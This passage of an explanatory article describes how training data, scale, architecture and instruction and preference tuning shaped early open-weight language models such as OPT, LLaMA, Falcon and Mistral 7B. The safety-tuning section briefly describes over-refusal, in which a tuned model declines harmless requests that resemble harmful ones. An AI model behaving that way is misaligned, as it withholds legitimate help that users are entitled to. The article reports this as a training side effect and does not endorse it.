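# How instruction tuning and training choices shaped the behaviour of early open-weight language models

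## Open-weight language models and how they are turned into assistants

An open-weight language model is one whose developer lets other people download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine what text it produces, and run the model or train it further. The developer may or may not publish the training data. Instruction tuning makes such a model behave as an assistant through a second, much shorter round of training on pairs of requests and desired responses. Between May 2022 and early 2024, companies, universities and volunteer groups released more than a dozen well-known open-weight models. They tuned these models on very different material: old academic datasets, answers that employees wrote by hand, conversations copied from ChatGPT, and judgements by people or other models of which answer was better.

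Access to the weights let researchers keep the model fixed and change the tuning data, or keep the data fixed and change the model, and compare the results. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with ChatGPT. Better models have long since replaced these early models, which are now of interest only for the record of which choice had which effect. That record consists of developers' own reports, experiments that vary one ingredient, studies with human raters, side-by-side comparisons of models before and after tuning, and safety tests.

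### Pretraining, and why a base model does not answer

Every model in this group began with pretraining. The developer gathers a large body of text, cuts it into tokens (units that may be a word or a part of one) and trains a neural network to predict each token from the tokens before it. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, write the probability of a text x of T tokens as a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

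Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens that precede $x_t$. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the token that in fact came next. To produce new text, software draws a token from the network's probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. A network with this training and no other is a base model. (The amount of text, its kind and the size of the network differed greatly from one base model to another.)

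A base model is trained to predict the next token, and nothing in the formula for that objective refers to a user. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following an instruction helpfully and safely. Most later recipes draw on their OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A base model continues a request as if it were the opening of a document. The likely continuation of a question is sometimes its answer, but on a worksheet it tends to be another question, and in a forum post it is usually more explanation of the problem.

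*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, when asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Given plain instructions of this kind, the model performed near zero on most tasks that require written output. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, had the same problem. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting the pattern of a random web page. Fortune (2022) described GPT-3 responding to the same prompt by writing more phrases like it.

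Open-weight models also had trouble following instructions. Meta released OPT in May 2022, having built it to match GPT-3 in size and performance. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported as a limitation that the model tended to respond to a direct instruction by simulating a dialogue that began with the instruction, instead of carrying it out. OPT also repeated itself and could get stuck in a loop. Drawing tokens at random, instead of always taking the most likely one, reduced the looping but didn't eliminate it.

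The base model may still be able to do the task if it is prompted differently. Users of GPT-3 learned to write prompts that looked like a document in which the answer comes next, such as a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. This is called in-context learning, and the examples guide the model's output without changing its weights. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot, and one with a few is called few-shot. In Wei and colleagues' tests of French-to-English translation, the base model scored 7.2 BLEU with no examples and 34.7 with five. BLEU measures overlap with a human reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. After instruction tuning on other kinds of task, with translation left out, the model scored 35.5 with no examples. On this task, tuning raised the score about as much as five examples in the prompt did. These figures come from a single large, closed model,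 and models learn translation well from web text, so the results do not establish how much tuning can help with other models or tasks.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning continues the training of the base model on a far smaller set of texts, each a request followed by a good response. Wei and colleagues, who named the method, reused 62 existing datasets for language research, covering tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and question answering. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrased the task as a request to a person. They called the resulting model FLAN.

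Wei and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the instructions or just from practice on many tasks by training a second model on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions. Averaged over four groups of tasks absent from training, the model trained with instructions scored 55.2 and the one trained without them scored 37.3. This comparison is unfair to the second model, which had never seen an instruction before the test. But a third model, which saw only the names of the task and dataset in both training and testing, scored 47.0, so the phrasing did matter. FLAN gained little on tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence, which its base model had already been trained to do. It beat the base model on three of seven such tasks.

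Later developers drew on other sources. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, compared twelve instruction datasets and sorted them by origin. Some recast academic datasets, as FLAN does, while others were written from scratch by people or generated by OpenAI's models. ShareGPT consists of conversations with ChatGPT and similar systems that users posted online. Responses from a stronger model are known as imitation data. The datasets differ greatly in form, with responses averaging 31 tokens in the paper's sample of Google's later Flan collection and 358 in ShareGPT.

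The training itself is nearly the same as pretraining, with one change. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, counts only the tokens of the response. For a sequence of n tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, the loss that Wang and colleagues use amounts to

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, and $m_j$ is 1 for a token of the response and 0 for a token of the prompt. The zeros are the mask. They remove the prompt from the sum, but the prompt still sits inside $t_{<j}$, so the model reads it and conditions on it. What the model does not get is practice in writing the user's side.

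If the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their sum, 2.30, which is also −log 0.1 because the probabilities multiply to 0.1. The least expected token adds most to the loss, so training pushes hardest to raise its probability. If the prompt had two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9, they would add 4.61 and 0.11 without the mask, and about two thirds of the new total, 7.01, would come from the user's words. With the mask, the loss is 2.30 whatever the prompt's probabilities are. The model computes each probability from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have chosen others, a practice called teacher forcing. In a conversation of several turns, the sum includes only the tokens in the assistant's turns.

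The mask requires a chat template, which marks where one speaker stops and the other starts. Wang and colleagues put one special marker before each user message, another before each assistant message, and an end-of-text marker after each assistant message. The end marker counts as part of the response, so the model learns to produce it, and at run time the software stops the output when it appears. A base model has learned where documents end, but it hasn't been trained to stop after one reply. Zhang and colleagues used a cruder format to get OPT to hold a conversation, with lines that began alternately with "Person 1:" and "Person 2:", and cut its replies off at 32 tokens. Templates differ between models, and using the wrong one can spoil a tuned model's replies because the input is unlike anything in its tuning data.

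Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many small laboratories and hobbyists used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2021. LoRA keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training changes only B and A, and minimises the same loss function as before. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT works with vectors of 4,096 numbers, so one square matrix in its attention layers holds about 16.8 million weights. With an inner dimension of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Wang and colleagues updated all the weights, even in a model with 65 billion parameters, so their results would need to be tested separately for LoRA.

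### Preference training

The masked loss rewards the model for reproducing one given response, token by token. It cannot account for whether another response would have been just as good, or whether the model's own usual answer is too long or partly wrong. Preference training instead uses data in which a person or a model judge (a language model used to score responses) compares two or more responses to the same prompt.

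InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues described, set the pattern. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the work went in this order:

1. The contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on them in the ordinary supervised way. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several outputs of the tuned model for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer.
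3. On a further 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, the tuned model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the tuned model towards higher scores.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which several open-weight developers adopted from late 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

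OpenAI's raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. With the same raters, versions of GPT-3 tuned only on recast academic datasets won under 30 percent of comparisons against the model from step 1, while InstructGPT won 73 percent. The prompts surely explain part of that gap. They came from OpenAI's customers, and nearly half asked for free writing, which is rare in academic datasets.

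The numbers measure these raters' preferences on that mix of prompts. Raters who had supplied no training data agreed with the others at about the same rate, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the preferences of a few contractors. InstructGPT still invented facts and gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. It also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the last stage of training.

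In its announcement of the model, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suggested that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since tuning used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining. A stronger form of this idea, which researchers later called the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that knowledge and ability come almost entirely from pretraining, and tuning teaches mainly the format and style of answers. The 2 percent figure makes the view plausible but doesn't prove it, because a small amount of training can in principle change a model a good deal.

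### Safety tuning

A model that follows instructions more readily will also follow harmful ones more readily. OpenAI made this point about InstructGPT and concluded that models would have to refuse some instructions, which it called an open research problem. The problem was harder for developers of open-weight models, since they cannot filter or monitor what a downloaded model writes.

Some developers did no safety tuning at first. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, which they attributed to the unmoderated Reddit discussions in its pretraining data. They left the model that way because they wanted to replicate GPT-3 for research. Developers who did apply safety tuning used the training methods already described, with different data. In supervised tuning, the model is trained on harmful requests paired with responses that decline them. In preference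 tuning, raters mark the safer of two responses as the better one. Training makes refusals more likely after similar prompts, as it would any other response, but the model may pick up on the wrong similarity. If the training set contains many refusals of questions about shooting people and few harmless questions about shooting photographs, the model may learn to associate the word "shoot" with refusal. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

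### The models, 2022 to 2023

The first open-weight developers to tune their models followed FLAN's approach. Google tuned its T5 models on 1,836 tasks and released them as Flan-T5. Longpre, Hou and colleagues published the data and methods in *The Flan Collection* (2023). BigScience, a research collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants, trained BLOOM on text in 46 human languages, using a grant of French public computing time. BLOOM's tuned version, BLOOMZ, also learned from recast academic tasks.

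LLaMA changed the direction of open-weight development. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that Meta's model of 13 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of its size, and mentioned instruction tuning only briefly, as promising. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week copies were circulating without its permission. Stanford's Alpaca followed in March. According to *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*, its 52,000 examples came from an OpenAI model and cost less than 500 dollars to generate. This low price influenced much of the work that followed, but OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models. Databricks therefore had its employees write 15,000 examples for Dolly, and OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote and rated conversations in many languages. Both groups released their data under licences that allow commercial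 use. In July 2023, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presented base models together with chat models, which had received preference training on a scale that no open-weight developer had attempted before.

| Released | Model | Developer | Base model | Source of tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | OPT | Meta AI | itself a base model | none at release |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | itself a base model | none; BLOOMZ (November 2022) used recast academic tasks |
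| October 2022 | Flan-T5 | Google | T5 | recast academic tasks, with some worked reasoning and dialogue |
| Early 2023 | Pythia | EleutherAI | itself a base model | none |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta AI | itself a base model | none in the released weights |
| March 2023 | Alpaca | Stanford University | LLaMA | 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 |
| March 2023 | Vicuna | LMSYS, a group of university researchers | LLaMA | 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT |
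| April 2023 | Dolly 2.0 | Databricks | Pythia | 15,000 examples by employees |
| April 2023 | OpenAssistant | LAION and volunteers | Pythia and LLaMA | conversations written and rated by volunteers |
| May 2023 | Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | its own | for the Instruct versions, mainly ChatGPT dialogues |
| May 2023 | MPT | MosaicML | its own | for the Instruct version, Dolly's data and Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness |
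| July 2023 | Llama 2-Chat | Meta | Llama 2 | 27,540 annotated examples, then over a million human comparisons |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral AI | Mistral 7B | public instruction datasets |
| October 2023 | Zephyr | Hugging Face | Mistral 7B | ChatGPT dialogues, then comparisons judged by GPT-4 |

The release history in the table proves little by itself about the effects of tuning. Vicuna and Dolly differ in both their data and their base model, so a reader who finds Vicuna the better assistant cannot tell which difference is responsible. Open-weight models have since moved far beyond this group. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, on about 40 trillion tokens, compared with at most 1.4 trillion for LLaMA, and its context window is 10 million tokens, compared with 2,048.

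### The tests

Most of the comparisons rely on the same few benchmarks. GPT-4's judgments determine the scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.
- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics problems in words, most of which take several steps.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard): 23 varied reasoning tasks on which Google's PaLM model had scored below human raters.
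- TyDiQA: questions in 11 languages of very different structure; Wang and colleagues supplied the passage that contains the answer.
- HumanEval: short programming problems, which a program passes if it runs correctly; Wang and colleagues call it Codex-Eval.
- Natural Questions: real questions that people typed into Google's search engine, often posed without any source text so that the model must answer from memory.
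- TruthfulQA: questions that invite a common misconception, scored for truth and for whether the answer is informative.
- ToxiGen: prompts that invite hateful text about particular groups of people, with a count of how often the model produces it.
- AlpacaEval: 805 open-ended instructions, scored by how often GPT-4 prefers the model's response to one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.
- MT-Bench: 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.

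## What the base model contributes through data, scale and architecture

Wang and colleagues tuned four base models on the same data to measure how much the base model matters. Developers' reports and ablations (experiments that change a single choice) help explain the differences.

### One tuning mixture on four base models

The four base models each had just under 7 billion parameters. All were tuned on the same mixture of seven datasets: Flan, Dolly, OpenAssistant, a set of worked reasoning examples, and three sets containing responses from OpenAI's models. The training format and the tests were also the same.

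| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Average | AlpacaEval | HumanEval | TyDiQA | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 | 25.9 | 8.9 | 24.1 | 27.9 | 13.5 | 32.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 | 23.5 | 20.9 | 32.8 | 29.2 | 16.0 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1.0 trillion | 38.3 | 48.6 | 29.1 | 43.5 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 44.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 trillion | 45.7 | 57.3 | 33.9 | 52.8 | 44.2 | 37.0 | 49.2 |

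With the same tuning data, the average score more than doubles from the weakest base model to the strongest. Wang and colleagues thought LLaMA's lead was "likely" due to its much larger number of pretraining tokens, and the averages rise with the token counts. In the same team's comparison of datasets, the choice of tuning data also changed scores a great deal.

The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because the four models also differ in their text sources, filtering, tokenizers and architecture. Some individual scores suggest that the sources mattered. OPT trails Pythia most in programming, where it scored 8.9 against Pythia's 20.9. Pythia was trained on the whole Pile, a public collection of text that includes code. Zhang and colleagues trained OPT on only some parts of the Pile, which did not include the code. More tokens of the same text would probably not have helped OPT much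 with programming. On AlpacaEval, OPT scored slightly higher than Pythia despite being trained on fewer tokens.

Even that count is uncertain. OPT's corpus contains 180 billion tokens, but Zhang and colleagues planned the training schedule for 300 billion, so the model may have been trained on much of the corpus more than once.

LLaMA and Llama 2 are the closest pair. They have the same number of parameters at this size and a very similar design, but for Llama 2 Meta changed the mix of data sources and doubled both the context window and the number of training tokens. Wang and colleagues also tested both models before tuning, on the five benchmarks other than AlpacaEval. Llama 2's average lead was almost the same before tuning (7.5 points) as after (7.2), but its lead on individual benchmarks changed more. It grew from 2 points to 12 on GSM8K and shrank from 10.3 to 4.4 on MMLU. A base model's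 score on one benchmark was therefore a poor predictor of its score on that benchmark after tuning.

Model size had an effect of similar magnitude. With the same tuning mixture, LLaMA averaged 45.2 at 13B parameters, 54.1 at 30B and 56.7 at 65B. Llama 2 7B averaged 45.7, about the same as LLaMA 13B.

### What the developers trained on

Token counts rose roughly tenfold between 2022 and 2023, and filtered web pages became the main source.

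| Model | Pretraining tokens | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | corpus of about 180 billion | news, stories and books; parts of the Pile; Reddit threads; mostly English |
| Pythia | 300 billion | the Pile |
| BLOOM | about 350 billion | 46 human and 13 programming languages; 38% from a web crawl |
| LLaMA | 1.0 trillion (7B, 13B); 1.4 trillion (33B, 65B) | 82% web; 4.5% each of code, Wikipedia and books; 2.5% scientific papers; 2% Stack Exchange |
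| Llama 2 | 2.0 trillion | public online text in a new mix |
| Falcon | 1.5 trillion (7B); 1.0 trillion (40B); 3.5 trillion (180B) | for the 180B model: 84% web; 6% books; 5% conversations; 3% code; 2% technical text |
| Mistral 7B | undisclosed | undisclosed |

The Pile follows the older approach of picking out sources that people consider good. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, count 40 percent of it as technical text, 15 percent as books and only 28 percent as web pages of any kind. *Pythia* (2023) describes a family of models trained on this material in the same order at every size. This makes the family useful for studying the effects of size, and its developers also used it to examine memorisation and gender bias.

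BLOOM's volunteers also chose most of their sources by hand. Le Scao and colleagues report that any group of three or more people fluent in a language could add it to the list of languages if they agreed to select its sources. The corpus was 1.61 terabytes, about 30 percent of it English, 16 percent simplified Chinese, 13 percent French and 11 percent code. The token count comes from *BLOOM+1* (2022), a follow-up study that added languages to the model.

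Meta relied on automatic filters for LLaMA's web text. Software removed duplicate lines and non-English pages, and a language model scored the remaining text for quality. Meta then trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from pages picked at random, and discarded those that did not resemble the cited ones. Text filtered this way made up two thirds of the training mix. The rest of the web text came from C4, an existing public dataset with simpler filters, because early experiments had shown that combining differently filtered copies of the web improved results.

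### Training small models past the compute-optimal point

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between a larger model and more text. They found that most developers had made their models too large and trained them on too little text. By their estimate, a model with 10 billion parameters should be trained on about 200 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. OPT-175B and BLOOM were trained on at most about two per parameter.

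Meta deliberately trained its smaller LLaMA models on far more tokens per parameter than DeepMind recommended. LLaMA 7B has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, or about 149 per parameter. The 65B model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 21 per parameter, which is close to DeepMind's recommendation.

Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The compute that went into LLaMA 7B could therefore have trained a model of N parameters on 20N tokens, where

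$$N \times 20N = 6.7 \times 10^{9} \times 1.0 \times 10^{12}, \qquad N \approx 1.8 \times 10^{10}$$

For the compute used to train LLaMA 7B, DeepMind's rule would recommend a model with 18 billion parameters, trained on about 370 billion tokens. If the rule held, this model would have scored somewhat higher than LLaMA 7B. But the compute needed to generate each token also grows with the number of parameters, so the larger model would need about 2.7 times as much per token. *LLaMA* gives this as the reason for its long training, noting that DeepMind's rule minimises training compute but leaves out the compute needed to use the model. Size was an even more practical concern for open-weight models, since many people who downloaded the weights had only one graphics card.

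The 7B LLaMA model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens. Meta tracked several benchmarks during training, and scores on most of them rose steadily as the model's prediction error fell. Two were exceptions, including SIQA, where scores fluctuated so much that Meta doubted the benchmark's reliability. Because the corpus and architecture stay fixed within a training run, this is better evidence about the effect of token count than a comparison of OPT with LLaMA. It is still imperfect, because Meta gradually lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight update) over the run, and a model halfway through such a schedule differs from one that has completed a schedule half as long.

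### Separating tokens, corpus and architecture

Almazrouei and colleagues ran the most useful controlled comparisons while designing Falcon. They trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on either 27 billion or 350 billion tokens, varying the corpus or the architecture. The scores are average accuracy on English tasks, mostly multiple-choice, with no examples in the prompt.

| Corpus and architecture | 27 billion tokens | 350 billion tokens |
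|---|---|---|
| The Pile, standard architecture | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| RefinedWeb, standard architecture | 53.2 | 59.8 |
| The Pile, Falcon's architecture | 51.1 | 56.6 |

Training on 13 times as many tokens raised the score by 6.1 points with data from the Pile and by 6.6 with RefinedWeb, the Falcon team's own web dataset. Switching from the Pile to RefinedWeb raised it by 1.5 to 2 points. Using Falcon's architecture lowered it by 0.6 to 1.2 points, which the team attributed mainly to the model having slightly fewer parameters. Scores here vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so only the effect of token count is well outside the noise in every comparison.

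These results make Wang and colleagues' explanation more plausible. They can't show how much of the gap between OPT and LLaMA that explanation accounts for, because the models were much smaller and weren't tuned as assistants. The tasks also include no programming, where OPT's corpus seems to have hurt it most.

### What the corpus changed

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) argued that web text alone was good enough for training if it was filtered and deduplicated, contrary to what many developers had believed. The Falcon team tested this with models of 3 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens. Almost raw web text gave an average accuracy of 57.4 percent. Filtering raised this to 58.2, and removing duplicates raised it to 59.8, compared with 57.9 for the Pile and 59.6 for C4. The team acknowledged that the lead over C4 was too small to count. RefinedWeb's main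 advantage over C4 was its size, which allowed training on trillions of tokens.

The team then replaced 1 to 100 percent of the web text with books, technical writing or conversations. None of these raised accuracy significantly, and replacing more than 50 percent with books or technical writing lowered it. Conversations did the least harm. The team suggested this might be because conversations show people asking questions and giving instructions, which is closer to the test tasks. If so, conversations in pretraining might matter more for an assistant than these scores suggest, but the experiment did not include instruction tuning.

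Adding small amounts of code or other languages to the training data had little effect on English performance. With 5 percent code, or 10 percent text in other European languages, average accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the English-only model's 53.7. On a smaller and less noisy set of tasks, it fell by 0.7 to 1 point. A heavier multilingual mix lowered scores more in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), the study that BigScience ran to settle BLOOM's design. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 41.72 when trained on the OSCAR web corpus and 38.55 when trained on a multilingual version of it. Both studies used only English or mainly English tasks, so their results don't show how much multilingual training helps in other languages.

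All these ablations measure accuracy. Claims that a corpus shaped the character of a model's answers are mostly developers' guesses. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the Reddit discussions they blamed for OPT's toxic output also made it better at recognising hate speech. When they asked models whether a statement was racist or sexist, OPT scored 0.667 and GPT-3 scored 0.628 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. When the prompt included a few examples and a "neither" option, OPT scored 0.812 and GPT-3 scored 0.672. The explanation is reasonable, but they reported no version of OPT trained without Reddit, and they noted that OpenAI's service may have added safety controls that affected GPT-3's answers.

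Meta similarly guessed that LLaMA 65B scored lower than DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU (63.4 against 67.5) because it was trained on fewer books and academic papers. The two models were about the same size, but LLaMA's corpus had only 177 gigabytes of books and papers, while DeepMind had used up to 2 terabytes of books. In this case, nobody tested the guess by retraining LLaMA with more books.

### What size changed

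The LLaMA models provide better evidence about the effect of size than about the effect of data. The 7B and 13B models trained on the same data mix and the same number of tokens, as did the 33B and 65B models. Comparing the 13B and 33B models isolates the effect of size less well because the 33B model also trained on more tokens.

| LLaMA model | Tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | Toxicity score | Toxicity score with a request for politeness |
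|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.0 trillion | 35.1 | 11.0 | 33% | 0.106 | 0.081 |
| 13B | 1.0 trillion | 46.9 | 17.8 | 47% | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 33B | 1.4 trillion | 57.8 | 35.6 | 52% | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| 65B | 1.4 trillion | 63.4 | 50.9 | 57% | 0.128 | 0.141 |

Larger models answered more factual questions correctly and solved more problems. As these base models grew, their answers also became more truthful, but their output became more toxic. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of about 100,000 prompts. In the last column, each prompt began with an instruction to complete the sentence in a polite, respectful and unbiased manner. This instruction reduced toxicity in the three smaller models but increased it in the largest.

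### Position encoding

Architecture had much smaller effects on answers. Most of the architectural choices concern attention. All these models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

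Nothing in this comparison depends on word order, so a developer usually adds position information. GPT-3 learned a separate vector for each position, and OPT largely copied its design. LLaMA and Falcon use rotary encoding. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R is the rotation for one step, the comparison between a query q at position i and a key k at position j becomes

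$$(R^{i}q) \cdot (R^{j}k) = q \cdot (R^{\,j-i}k)$$

The result depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Suppose a query and a key start out pointing the same way and each position rotates them by 10 degrees. If they are three positions apart, they differ by 30 degrees and their dot product is 0.87 of its full value, whether they are at the start of the text or a thousand tokens later.

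BLOOM and MPT use ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which leaves the vectors alone and subtracts a penalty for distance:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j)$$

Here d is the length of the vectors and m is a fixed slope, different for each head. With a slope of 0.5, the score of a token four positions back drops by 2, which cuts its weight relative to the current token by a factor of about 7. Heads with a small slope can still attend to distant tokens.

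ALiBi's main benefit is that its penalty works the same way at distances that never occurred in training. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that its models could handle inputs more than six times as long as their training inputs and still beat strong baselines at predicting text.

It is unclear whether choosing ALiBi or rotary position encoding affects accuracy on ordinary, shorter inputs, because two studies disagree. BigScience's 1.3-billion-parameter models averaged 43.70 with ALiBi, 41.46 with rotary encoding and 41.23 with no position encoding. (A transformer whose tokens attend only to earlier ones gets some information about order from that restriction alone.) The Falcon team found a slight advantage for rotary encoding at 1 billion parameters, where it scored 50.0 and ALiBi 49.2, but both scored 54.4 at 3 billion. The studies used different corpora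 and tasks, and differences of this size are close to the noise in Falcon's tests.

Other changes to the layers had equally modest effects. Both teams tested SwiGLU, the activation function in LLaMA's layers, at about 1 billion parameters. The Falcon team measured 49.2 with and without it, and BigScience measured 42.95 with it and 42.79 without. BigScience did find that an extra normalisation step directly after the input lowered the average from 43.46 to 42.24 after 300 billion tokens, though BLOOM still includes this step.

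### Grouped-query attention and memory

When a model writes an answer, software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new one. This store is called the key-value cache, and its size per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{dimensions per head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

LLaMA 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and for every token each head caches one key and one value of 128 numbers each. Software commonly stores each number in 2 bytes, so the cache takes 2 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 2 = 524,288 bytes, or 0.5 MiB, per token. A text of 4,096 tokens would need 2 GiB, though LLaMA's own limit was 2,048 tokens, or 1 GiB. Each conversation needs its own cache, so a server handling 16 conversations of 4,096 tokens at once would need 32 GiB, more than twice the size of the model's weights.

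Grouped-query attention reduces the cache by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head. Mistral 7B has the same 32 layers and 32 query heads as LLaMA 7B, but only 8 key-value heads, each shared by four query heads. The cache falls to 0.125 MiB per token, or 0.5 GiB at 4,096 tokens. Falcon 7B uses multiquery attention, the extreme version, with a single key-value head per layer. For Falcon 180B, the Falcon team estimated that 8 key-value heads cut the cache for 2,048 tokens from 10 GB to 335 MB.

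Sharing keys and values removes some parameters, so it could make a model worse. The Falcon team tested this with 3-billion-parameter models. Average accuracy was 54.4 with ordinary attention, 54.6 with 8 key-value heads and 52.7 with one. The drop to 52.7 is within the team's margin of error, but the single-head model also scored measurably lower on the smaller, less noisy set of tasks. The model with 8 heads showed no detectable loss of accuracy, though it became slightly worse at predicting text from the Pile, where its error rose from 0.807 to 0.819. For users, grouped-query attention therefore mainly affects speed, cost and the length of text that fits in memory.

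### Sliding-window attention and the case of Mistral 7B

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) combined grouped-query attention with a second efficiency measure, sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to the previous 4,096 tokens. Information from further back can still arrive indirectly, because a token in the second layer attends to tokens that have already received information from up to 4,096 tokens further back in the first layer, and so on through the stack. After 32 layers, the theoretical maximum reach is 32 × 4,096, or about 131,000 tokens, though this figure doesn't measure how much of the information is retained.

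The window also limits the size of the cache, which has 4,096 slots and stores token i in slot i mod 4,096. Each new token therefore overwrites one that has just left the window. For a text of 32,768 tokens, this keeps Mistral's cache at 0.5 GiB instead of 4 GiB. Jiang and colleagues also measured a doubling of speed at 16,000 tokens. They stated that the smaller cache did not affect quality, but published no comparison with a version without the window. Mistral AI soon dropped the window, and *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) notes that version 0.2 of the Instruct model handles 32,000 tokens without it.

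Mistral 7B performed much better than its size suggested. Mistral AI tested all the models with the same software, scoring the most common of several sampled answers to each GSM8K problem. Mistral 7B scored 52.2 percent, against 16.0 for Llama 2 7B and 34.3 for Llama 2 13B. Jiang and colleagues estimated that it matched a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning and comprehension, but only 1.9 times its size on factual knowledge. They attributed the smaller gain to the limited amount of knowledge that 7 billion parameters can store.

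The paper "Mistral 7B" credits sliding-window attention and grouped-query attention with improving the model's performance as well as its efficiency. These methods seem unlikely to explain much of its lead in mathematics, because the window doesn't cut anything off in prompts shorter than 4,096 tokens, and grouped heads gave no clear gain in accuracy in Falcon's tests. The choice of pretraining text and the length of training, neither of which Mistral AI disclosed, are more probable causes. Zephyr, which Hugging Face tuned from Mistral 7B, inherits the effects of both.

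## Experiments that change only the instruction dataset

Wang and colleagues also kept the base model fixed, tuning separate copies of LLaMA 13B on twelve instruction datasets and two mixtures. Each of the twelve datasets lowered at least one benchmark score relative to the untuned model. Only the larger mixture raised all five scores that could be compared with the untuned model's.

### Four sources of instruction data

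Converted tasks are academic datasets recast as requests, as in FLAN. The original answers are unchanged and are often a single word or a short phrase. SuperNI (Super-NaturalInstructions) covers more than 1,600 tasks of this kind, and Flan V2 is Google's later collection. CoT (chain of thought) is the part of Flan V2 in which people wrote out the reasoning behind each answer.

People wrote the Dolly and OpenAssistant datasets, and ShareGPT consists of shared conversations. OpenAI's models generated six of the others, including Baize, in which ChatGPT wrote both sides of each conversation.

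| Dataset | Who or what wrote the answers | Examples | Mean prompt (tokens) | Mean answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperNI | converted tasks | 96,913 | 291 | 39 |
| CoT | converted tasks with human reasoning | 100,000 | 266 | 53 |
| Flan V2 | converted tasks | 100,000 | 356 | 31 |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 15,011 | 118 | 91 |
| OpenAssistant | volunteers | 34,795 | 35 | 213 |
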